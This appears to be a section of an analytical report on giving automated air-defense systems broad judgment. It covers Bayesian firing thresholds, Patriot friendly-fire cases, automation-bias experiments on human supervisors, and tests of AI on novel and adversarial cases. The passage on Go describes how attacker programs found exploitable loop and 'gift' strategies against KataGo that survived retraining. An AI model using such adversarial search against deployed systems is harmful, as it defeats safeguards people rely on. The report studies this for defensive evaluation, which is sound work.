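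Perrow, however, counts an accident as a true system accident only if nobody did anything seriously wrong, and he excludes Chernobyl and Bhopal because people there made large, avoidable mistakes. Soldiers and officials knew about Patriot's false tracks and the unreliable Mode 4 before the 2003 losses, so those losses may not qualify either. Even Three Mile Island, his main example, is doubtful. In September 1977, operators at a plant near Toledo, Ohio, cut back emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did, and an engineer's memo described the danger that year. Perrow answers that warnings always outnumber accidents and stand out only in retrospect. That explains why people missed these warnings, but it doesn't show that nobody could have foreseen the accident.

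Perrow's theory also doesn't predict how often these inevitable accidents will happen. A commander would tolerate a defense that killed a friendly crew once in a hundred wars, but not one that did so every week.

Perrow's evidence on judgment is mixed. At Three Mile Island, a new arrival understood what the others had missed and probably saved the plant from a full meltdown, but only two hours into the accident. Perrow also argues that fast processes need central control, while unexpected interactions need decisions by the people closest to them, and that an organization can hardly have both. In air defense, a Patriot crew can see its own screen, but a headquarters is more likely to know whose aircraft are in the air.

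An AI judge might combine the two if it had the headquarters' information and worked at the battery's speed, but it would also be another complicated part of the system. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow warns that precautions can create new kinds of accident by adding complexity. He recommends abandoning the most dangerous systems, scaling them back or loosening the coupling between their parts, none of which depends on better judgment in the last few seconds.

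### How strong the evidence must be

These arguments establish that rules will misfire somewhere. How much that matters depends on how common real threats are. The earlier formula for silent contacts is a special case of Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads:

odds of hostile after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | hostile) / P(evidence | friendly)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the object is hostile than if it is friendly.

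The two wrong shots of 2003 were about 0.005 percent of the coalition's 41,000 sorties but 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements. The first figure measures the risk to a friendly pilot on a given flight, and the second measures how often a decision to fire was wrong. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with 60 batteries in the field, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a tiny chance of failure could kill someone.

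With nine enemy missiles among 41,000 friendly sorties, the odds that a contact is a missile are 1 to 4,556 before a crew looks at any evidence. To be 95 percent confident, the crew needs odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence must favor "hostile" by 19 × 4,556, or about 86,600 to 1. In a mass attack with ten missiles for every friendly aircraft, evidence favoring "hostile" by about 2 to 1 would be enough.

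The 2003 odds are rough, because a single sortie can produce several contacts or none at a given battery. Evidence strong enough to overcome odds of 86,600 to 1 is also not always hard to get. Aircraft almost never fly as fast as a ballistic missile, so a reliable speed measurement alone might be enough. But an anti-radiation missile can fly much more like a descending jet. None of the nine missiles that the Patriots engaged was an anti-radiation missile, so the prior odds against that label for the Tornado were even longer.

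Bayes' rule also shows how much weaker the combined evidence from several weak signs is when they share a cause, as they did for the jet at the port. Suppose every missile shows four signs, and each sign appears on 5 percent of friendly aircraft. If the signs are independent, the likelihood ratio is 20 × 20 × 20 × 20, or 160,000, and at the 2003 odds the contact is 97 percent likely to be a missile. Now suppose one friendly flight in 1,000 has an electrical fault that produces all four signs at once. The ratio then can't exceed 1,000, and the chance that the contact is a missile drops to about 18 percent.

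If a share *u* of friendly aircraft looks exactly like a missile for reasons nobody has considered, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/*u*. A designer who promises 95 percent confidence at the 2003 odds is also promising that *u* is below one in 86,600. Studying the known causes of error can't establish that bound, because *u* covers the unknown ones.

### Where to set the firing threshold

Ninety-five percent sounds cautious, but it contains a judgment about costs. Let *p* be the chance that an object is hostile, *F* the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft, and *M* the cost of letting a missile through. Firing is better on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

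*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A threshold of 95 percent makes sense only if a wrong shot is 19 times as bad as a miss.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply this reasoning to an autonomous weapon. They use signal detection theory, a standard method for deciding when a reading is a real signal and when it is noise. The designer assigns a value to each of the four outcomes (a threat engaged or missed, a harmless object engaged or spared) and sets the threshold that gives the best average result. If the two correct outcomes cost nothing, the evidence must satisfy:

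likelihood ratio > (odds of friendly before the evidence) × *F* / *M*

Suppose a jet carries two people, a missile would kill 28, as one did at Dhahran, interceptors always work, and only lives count. A crew should then fire at anything with more than a 6.7 percent chance of being a missile. But most missiles don't hit a crowded barracks. If one in ten would, and the rest would kill no one, the average loss is 2.8 lives and the threshold rises to 42 percent. At the 2003 odds, a crew using that threshold needs evidence that favors "missile" by about 3,250 to 1. In the mass attack, it should fire unless the evidence favors "friendly" by more than 14 to 1.

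A fixed threshold can't be right for both heavy missile attacks and skies filled mostly with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with more than 4,000 friendly sorties per enemy missile. But a rule can take the expected mix of traffic as an input, so a change in that mix is not in itself a reason to want broad judgment. Someone still has to estimate the mix correctly, and observers aboard Gettysburg mistakenly believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

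Douer and Meyer add that a weapon's designers and operators may value the outcomes differently. If so, the software and the crew can reach different decisions about firing from the same assessment of the evidence.

### The case for narrower criteria, and against it

The RAF board's advice to base the missile criteria on Iraq's known weapons shows how hard it is to reduce false alarms without missing more real threats. Criteria limited to those weapons would match fewer friendly flight paths, but crews would also miss any weapon that Iraq had bought or modified without the coalition's knowledge.

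Suppose narrower criteria would have saved one jet and its crew of two over the whole war. Counting only lives, the change is worthwhile unless unlisted missiles would be expected to kill more than two people. These missiles might kill few people directly, because they aim at radars, and the one that an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery that March hurt nobody. They could kill more people indirectly, because a battery without a radar can't stop the next ballistic missile. If that missile would kill 28 people, the narrower criteria do more harm than good once the chance of this sequence exceeds one in 14.

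The Ministry of Defence summary makes a good case for applying the board's advice to Iraq in 2003, because the coalition had specific knowledge about the enemy. The same advice could be dangerous against a country with a large arms industry. An enemy who learns the criteria can also alter a missile so that it narrowly fails to meet them.

A defense could keep the broad criteria as an alarm and require narrower ones before a crew may fire without asking permission. Fewer false alarms would then lead to firing, and the defense would still respond to unknown weapons, provided the crew could use the extra time to learn more about the target. The isolated battery that shot down the Tornado might have learned very little in that time.

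### The argument for broad judgment

The case for giving a machine broad judgment can be put in five steps:

1. The threats and circumstances that a defense may face are open-ended.
2. Any finite set of fixed rules gives the wrong verdict in some of them.
3. Some of those verdicts will kill people unless someone or something corrects them in time.
4. People are too slow to do it.
5. So a machine has to exercise the judgment.

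War is open-ended, but commanders can limit how much of it an automatic weapon has to deal with. They can close an area to friendly aircraft, or allow automatic fire only while a separate warning of a missile launch is in force. Suppose that nine ten-minute warnings had covered all nine missile attacks in 2003, a total of 90 minutes in a 30-day war. If the 41,000 sorties were spread evenly and each produced one brief contact, only about 85 would have fallen within those periods. The prior odds that a contact was a missile would have improved from 1:4,556 to roughly 1:9.5, and the strength of evidence needed for 95 percent confidence would have fallen from 86,600:1 to about 180:1. The warning would have to come from a different sensor, because otherwise the same false track could both trigger the warning and draw automatic fire, endangering any friendly jet nearby. Such limits are also harder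 to keep when the enemy attacks continuously or friendly aircraft have to use the same sky.

The second step is sound wherever different situations produce the same readings, but a designer can choose which way a rule fails. For example, the rule can tell the system to hold fire and check when it is unsure. Suppose, as before, that a wrong shot kills 2 people on average and a miss kills 2.8. Suppose also that the check is always right, but the delay leads to 0.3 deaths on average. The best policy is then to fire when the probability that the target is hostile is above 85 percent, hold fire when it is below about 11 percent, and check in between. This works if the system estimates its uncertainty accurately. The Tornado met every criterion the software used to label it, so a rule for uncertain cases might never have applied. People also die when a defense does not fire, as they did in the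 attacks on USS Stark and the Dhahran barracks.

Making the first response reversible weakens the third step, because a wrong verdict need not be fatal. A crew can radio a warning, ask a fighter pilot to look, or move people into shelters. Stark's crew could have radioed its warning much earlier. A warning works only if the other side understands it, and the pilot of Iran Air Flight 655 probably did not. Reversible responses are weakest against ballistic missiles. Sheltering helps, but being able to abort an interceptor gives the crew only seconds more to decide.

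People are too slow to judge each missile in a large salvo, but some air threats leave them enough time. Stark's crew had more than an hour. When someone away from the weapon has the important fact, as at Dhahran, a faster judge at the weapon does not help unless that person passes the fact on. Even when people can't review every shot, they can still decide when to switch on automatic fire, what traffic to expect and which faults to report.

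Even if the first four steps were all true, the fifth would follow only if a machine also handled unforeseen cases better than the fixed rule does, in the time available and without making more mistakes elsewhere. The fact that people are slow is not evidence that a machine does this.

The argument for broad judgment is most persuasive in a mass attack where friendly aircraft share the sky with the missiles. Commanders can't close the airspace, holding fire lets missiles through, and nobody has time to check each contact. The enemy makes unforeseen cases more common by looking for ones that a fixed rule gets wrong. But the enemy will also look for ways to fool a machine that exercises judgment.

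### What judgment costs

Judgment is harder to predict than a rule. Douer and Meyer call systems "automated" if they respond to unambiguous events by clear, repeatable rules, and "autonomous" if they interpret an uncertain world and may behave unpredictably. People can look for gaps in a short list of criteria and warn pilots about them, but if a system weighs whatever seems relevant, they mostly have to run it to find out what it will do.

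Such testing takes many cases. A system with a chance *r* of a wrong shot per contact has probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ of getting through *n* independent tests without one. To be 95 percent confident that *r* is below the 2003 rate of two in 41,000, testers need about 3/*r*, or 61,400, friendly contacts with no wrong shots. The contacts must also resemble those in the next war, and testers can't include situations they haven't thought of. If engineers retrain the system, the old results may no longer apply.

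How much error is tolerable in a judge depends on its powers. A judge that could only veto shots in 2003, and that stopped 90 percent of the wrong ones, would have saved an average of 2.7 of the three airmen who died. At 2.8 lives lost for each missile let through, it would have done more good than harm if it wrongly vetoed fewer than about one in nine of the correct shots. If it could also start engagements, it could have wrongly fired on any of 41,000 friendly sorties, and doing so on one in 23,000 would have cancelled out the wrong shots it prevented. These figures favor giving a new judge only a veto at first, though a veto doesn't help when the rule has missed a threat.

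Human judgment has produced the same kind of error. Perrow summarizes Scott Snook's study of a 1994 incident in which two American fighter pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters flew past once to look at them before firing. Perrow judged the hundreds of corrective measures that followed largely irrelevant to what had gone wrong.

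Keeping a person in charge of an AI judge may add less than it seems to. Douer and Meyer propose a measure of how much of the outcome the person determines:

responsibility = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the person's decision, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's classification. The measure is the second divided by the first. If the machine labels half of all objects as targets and the person follows it 99 percent of the time, the measure is about 8 percent, even though the person makes every final decision. It doesn't measure the quality of those decisions, because someone who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 percent.

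Copies of one AI system would also tend to make the same mistakes. According to Riggs, two crews saw friendly F/A-18s labeled as missiles in 2003. Only one of the crews fired. If both batteries had relied on the same AI system and received the same data, a mistake at one would probably have been repeated at the other.

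## Experiments on people who supervise automation

The usual safeguard against fixed rules going wrong is to keep a person in charge of the machine. Experimenters can test how well this works in a way that accident reports can't, by having many people supervise the same machine, making it fail on purpose and counting how many notice.

Much of this research tests ideas from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. She wrote that designers tend to regard operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with the tasks designers couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest, and takes away the routine work that would have kept operators in practice.

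Supervisors' manual skills fade first. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output smoothly, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who has only watched for a long time may be a novice again, and will have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. Supervisors also know less about the plant's current state than operators who run it by hand. Those operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor has no time to do this in an emergency.

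Bainbridge also doubted that people could keep watching. She cited vigilance research from 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her most serious objection applies to machines that decide better than people do. If engineers install a computer because it can weigh more factors than an operator, and do it faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same human judgment that the engineers thought inadequate.

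Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and did not run any tests of her own. She predicted that supervisors would overlook a machine's failures and would do badly when they had to take over from it, and both predictions are fairly easy to test.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic test of the first prediction in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each spent a little over an hour at a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge moved into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right.

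The aid announced 88 of the 100 events correctly, gave no prompt for six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, and an error of commission is following a wrong instruction.

| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
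| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | No instruction given |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each contradicted by the map or a gauge. Students followed these 65 percent of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average they underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking its instructions were correct about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

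The aid still improved the overall score by five events in 100, so the experiment doesn't support removing automation, but it gives reason to doubt that the supervisor adds much. If the aid had controlled the buttons directly, it would have handled 88 of every 100 events correctly. The students corrected about 5.6 of its 12 failures but mishandled about five of the events that it had announced correctly, a net gain of less than one event in 100. Douer and Meyer showed in theory that a person who makes every final decision may contribute very little to the outcome, and this experiment provides a measured example. If the students' two error rates held for other machines, and all errors were equally bad, a supervisor would do more harm than good whenever the machine was wrong less than about 11 percent of the time.

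Professional pilots can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of a fire, but almost all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterward, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

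Skitka also tested whether adding a second person would reduce errors, in an experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the people working alone, though the second student also had arithmetic problems to do. Neither ordering people to verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside it made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions that people followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but had no effect on the number of events they missed.

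### Taking over after a failure

Supervisors who know that the machine has failed still have to do its job. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and then made the program fail. They measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They thought awareness most likely fell because people were passively receiving answers instead of working on the problem themselves. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept over the task.

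Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a more general version of this finding, called the lumberjack effect, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The name comes from the idea that a taller tree falls farther. According to this effect, more automation improves results and reduces work while the machine functions, but makes results worse when it fails.

The evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The analysts ranked the results within each experiment and calculated a correlation, which is +1 if performance always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand. For situation awareness, the average was −0.29, but the experiments had conflicting results. *Level of automation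 effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) was one exception. It tested 30 people on a simulated control task, and according to the meta-analysis, they had better situation awareness with more automation but also felt a heavier workload.

The trade-off was much stronger in the six experiments comparing machines that only analyze information with machines that also help choose an action. In air defense, this is roughly the difference between labeling a track and recommending a shot. The correlations in these experiments were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. But six experiments is a small sample, and a rank correlation shows only the direction of an effect, not its size. It would be −1 whether the extra automation slowed people by one second or thirty.

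The failures in these experiments were also complete breakdowns, which are hard to overlook. By contrast, a Patriot that labels a friendly jet as a missile goes on working normally in every other way. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" so that people would notice, but an engagement rule that meets an unforeseen case gives a definite answer and no error message.

Students took part in all but four of the 18 experiments, so trained people might do better. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested for the lumberjack effect in expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. While the dispute remains open, the laboratory figures are better evidence that the effect exists than that it is large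 among experts.

### Cadets, civilians and an AI adviser

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, using advice described as coming from an AI. Susceptibility to automation bias followed a curve like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident, so it did not simply decline as knowledge of AI increased.

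In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the wing taper and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough to be sure. After choosing, they usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could then keep their first answer or change it. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation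 was right.

| Easy rounds with AI advice | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change their answer to follow right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice, from rounds with wrong advice only | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 percent are shares of a total that includes rounds with correct advice, so they understate the chance that a person will follow wrong advice. The last row is closer to that chance, which is what a commander would want to know. It comes from a regression on 870 rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in it. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets. By either measure, the cadets followed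 wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals look too large for that. Participants received AI advice in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them. The table has 516. For the public, the expected number is 1,560 and the table has 1,592. The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

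Counting agreement as rejection could account for most of the apparent aversion. If half the advice was right, and the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice (77 percent of the time), about 199 of their 229 "rejections" would be cases of agreement. For the public, who scored 52 percent in practice, the figure would be about 414 of 718. The real difference in aversion could therefore be large despite the near-identical rates of 44.4 and 45.1 percent, with the cadets more willing to accept a correction. The same problem undermines the finding that both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues do warn that someone may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

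The practice scores also matter for judging automation bias, because 52 percent is barely better than guessing between two answers. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a source described as extensively tested, so following it is hardly a bias. The difference between the groups remains clear after the regression adjusts for practice score, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

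The public also answered three years before the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, because identifying an airplane from its shape takes no knowledge of technology and most people's understanding of AI had not changed much. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI came from the newer tools. The groups also differed in sex and nationality, since 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the public, and the public came from nine countries. These cadets resisted wrong advice better than that sample of the public, but the experiment can't show that West Point's training was the reason, and the researchers don't claim to have proved it.

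One result does suggest that the cadets weighed the advice with some care. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. In the comparison group, how the adviser was described had no measurable effect. These rates come from the paper's text. Its summary tables give overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

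The researchers' historical example of algorithm aversion is wrong. They write that the crew of Vincennes rejected a correct identification of Iran Air Flight 655, but the ship's Aegis system never identified it as an airliner.

### A crew with one minute and a live missile

The cadet experiment comes closest to air defense in its subject and time limit, but its task was easier in one respect. The cadets had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, and the researchers then reminded them of that answer. A Patriot crew sees the software's label first and may never form an opinion without it. Skitka's students, who did not have to answer first either, followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, while the cadets followed about one in 12 (8.3 percent). The tasks were too different to attribute the whole gap to answering first, but the gap is a good reason not to treat 8.3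 percent as the chance that an officer will approve a wrong shot.

The AI in that experiment was also wrong about half the time, so a cadet who ignored it would have lost nothing on average. Real crews work with machines that are right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Real crews may therefore be more likely than the cadets to follow a wrong label, especially if, like the Patriot crews of 2003, they have learned to trust the system without question. Following an accurate machine is usually sensible, so the habit is hard to break in the rare case when the machine is wrong.

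Boredom probably also makes the problem worse. Skitka's students had an event to deal with every 40 seconds, while American Patriot crews made 11 engagements in the whole 2003 war. None of these volunteers faced an incoming missile. That danger might keep a crew alert in a way that course credit does not, or it might make them fire at the first alarm. Checking a gauge took a second or two of a student's attention, but a crew that stops to check may lose its only chance to shoot.

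Which results are relevant depends on the firing mode. In semi-automatic mode, a crew that authorizes a shot at a mislabeled jet makes an error of commission, the kind the cadets resisted fairly well. In automatic mode, the crew has to step in without being asked. That is more like noticing an event that the aid did not report, which Skitka's students did far worse than people who had no aid. The cadet experiment could not test this, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating it with sergeants and officers later in their careers, but the same design could not test whether they would step in unprompted.

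In both the simulator and the easy aircraft rounds, the person had reliable evidence that the machine was wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 may have had such evidence available, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none. The volunteers also knew that the advice might be wrong and what a wrong answer would look like. The experiments therefore measure how well people check a machine against evidence they already have, which is a much narrower ability than broad judgment. The volunteers did not have to recognize a situation that nobody had described to them, find a fact missing from the display, or detect an enemy's deception.

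For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed", because she did not expect an operator to help. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. A country under missile attack can't easily choose to go without a defense, because people would also die without one. When there are minutes to respond, Bainbridge thought well-practiced responses could give a person time to work out what was wrong. She added that nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so training for such cases has to teach general problem-solving strategies.

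## Tests of AI systems on unfamiliar and hostile cases

People who supervise a machine tend to follow its mistakes, and they miss more of its failures when they have little else to do. An AI system doesn't get bored and can read every input at once, so it might do better, but it might only add its own blind spots. Researchers have tested AI systems on each of the four parts of broad judgment, mostly outside air defense, using photographs, board games, simulated computer networks and planning exercises. The systems did much better on some parts than on others.

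### Noticing that a case is new

A learned classifier works best on cases like the ones its designers trained it on. A difference between those cases and the ones it meets in use is called distribution shift. If *x* is a set of measurements and *y* the correct label, the shift means that

*P*(*x*, *y*) in training ≠ *P*(*x*, *y*) in use

The mix of objects may differ from the training data, as when a war has far more friendly flights per missile. The same measurements may come to indicate a different type of object, as when an enemy starts sending missiles along a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft. A type of object may also appear that was not in the training data.

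An ordinary classifier has to choose one of the labels it was trained on, so one trained on five types of aircraft and two types of missile will label a weather balloon as one of those seven. Open-set recognition is meant to handle such new types of object. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), which concerns recognizing drones by their radio signals, formally defines the goal as returning the correct label for any object from a class in the training data and "unknown" for any other object.

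Many methods give each object a novelty score, such as its distance from the nearest known class, and flag everything above a threshold. A common measure of such a score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unknown object scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect score gives 100. *SphOR* (2025) compares a new method with older ones on standard sets of small pictures:

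| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | OpenMax, an older method | SpHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6 digits | 4 digits | 89.4 | 99.1 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 6 | 4 | 69.5 | 94.5 |
| Vehicles against animals (CIFAR+50) | 4 | 50 | 79.6 | 97.2 |
| Many kinds of object (Tiny ImageNet) | 20 | 180 | 57.6 | 84.1 |

The new method is a large improvement, especially on the last test, where the older one barely beat guessing. That test is likely the hardest because many of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes look alike, whereas in the vehicle test a horse looks nothing like a truck. The number of unknown classes doesn't explain the difficulty, since the vehicle test also has far more unknown classes than known ones. Air defense has the same problem with resemblance, because the dangerous mistakes involve friendly aircraft that fly like missiles.

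If the novelty scores of known and unknown objects follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 5 percent of known objects, a detector with an AUROC of 99.1 catches about 96 percent of unknown objects, while one with 84.1 catches about 41 percent. Over the coalition's 41,000 sorties in 2003, either detector would have flagged about 2,050 ordinary flights. A threshold that flags only 1 percent of known objects would cut those false flags to 410, but the detectors would then catch about 85 and 18 percent of unknown objects, respectively. All the methods in the table used the same small image network, so a larger model might well do better.

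The way researchers choose the unknown classes can also make a test easier than it looks. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) uses data from industrial control systems and treats a random half of the classes as unknown. It puts a fifth of the samples from those classes into the validation set, which developers normally use to tune a system before its final test. If the researchers used those samples to set the novelty threshold, the unknown classes were not entirely unknown, whereas a real defense would have no samples of threats that first appear in the next war.

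Even a good novelty detector might not have prevented a Patriot crew from shooting down a Tornado in 2003, because the aircraft's track looked like that of a familiar missile and only its surroundings were unusual. The detector could have accounted for the nearby airfield only if its designers had included such information as an input.

### Go programs and opponents who search for weaknesses

The clearest evidence on deception comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker learned by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could get the neural network's response to any position, but it had no access to the network's internal settings.

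The attacker beat the 2022 version of KataGo in 97 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" a move. A visit is one step of the program's search through possible continuations, and about 64 a move are enough for superhuman play. The attacker won with an odd strategy that even amateurs can learn to counter. It got KataGo to form a loop of stones around a small group, and KataGo did not detect that the loop itself was about to be captured. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

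KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions that showed the trick. The retrained versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They also built their own defended program over nine rounds. In each round, an attacker looked for a way to win and the defender trained against it.

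| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Loop, by the last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Loop, by a fresh attacker | 81% | 512 |

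In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing in time. Training that attacker took 6 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The fresh attacker in the last row took less than 5 percent of the computing used for its opponent and had never encountered the intermediate versions.

Retraining did help against attacks already used against the program. In the nine-round experiment, each new defender quickly learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95 percent of games. More search also helped. According to *Beyond the Board*, an article about the research, the attacker that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version won only 27 percent when KataGo searched 16 times as much.

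Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. They built the first professional-level Go program based on a vision transformer, a different design from KataGo's, and it also lost to loops. They now suspect that the cause is how such programs train. A program that plays only against copies of itself may seldom reach positions that its copy would avoid, so training may never correct its misjudgments of them.

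KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that most of the later attacks still exploit the same loops. That makes the result less alarming in one way, since it isn't evidence of endless unrelated weaknesses. But it also means that thousands of examples taught the program to handle particular loops without teaching it the general idea, which a human beginner learns from a short explanation. Adding an exception to an engagement rule after each accident has the same limitation.

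The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the current version still has the weakness. The results remain useful as a warning about average scores, because nothing in KataGo's record against ordinary opponents suggested that such a simple trick would work.

An enemy could not easily copy the method against a real air defense. The Go attackers needed a huge number of practice games, and every practice shot at a Patriot battery would use up a missile and might reveal the plan. But an enemy that had bought, stolen or captured a copy of the software could practice in private. It also would not need to win 81 percent of the time if getting one missile through was enough. A defense's builders can run the same kind of search before they field it, and they have the advantage of working on the real system.

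### Cyber-defense agents on networks they never met

Defenders of computer networks have a similar problem, because the networks change constantly and attackers try new methods. Researchers train agents to defend networks using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and learns which ones earn a reward. An agent may learn facts about one network instead of learning how to defend networks in general.

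*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) reports a test of agents that attack networks rather than defend them. The researchers compared six agents, including older learning methods and some based on language models. They trained the agents on five versions of a network that differed only in the machines' numerical addresses, then tried them on a sixth. The new addresses alone caused a large drop in performance for some of them.

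A common remedy is to describe the network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines. The agent can then decide how to treat a machine based on its properties and neighbors instead of its address. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that such an agent defended networks it had never seen against attackers that behaved in new ways. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) reports tests of agents in CAGE Challenge 4, a public simulation for comparing cyber-defense agents. The agents handled networks of different sizes and layouts without retraining, defended about as well as standard agents, and used their actions more efficiently.

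So trained agents can cope with unfamiliar networks, at least in simulation and when their designers plan for it. The designers knew that network sizes and layouts would vary, so they built agents whose inputs and actions did not depend on them. That is a good way to handle foreseen changes, but the results are little evidence that the agents could handle changes the simulation doesn't include, such as a new type of device or an employee who does something harmless that looks like an attack.

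The attackers in these simulations also had fewer options than real ones, because even an attacker that behaved in a new way could only make moves the simulator allowed. The rules of Go limited the Go attackers too, but they trained against one particular defender until they found its weakness. Beating unfamiliar attackers is an easier test for a cyber-defense agent than beating an attacker trained specifically against it.

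### Using context in battle plans

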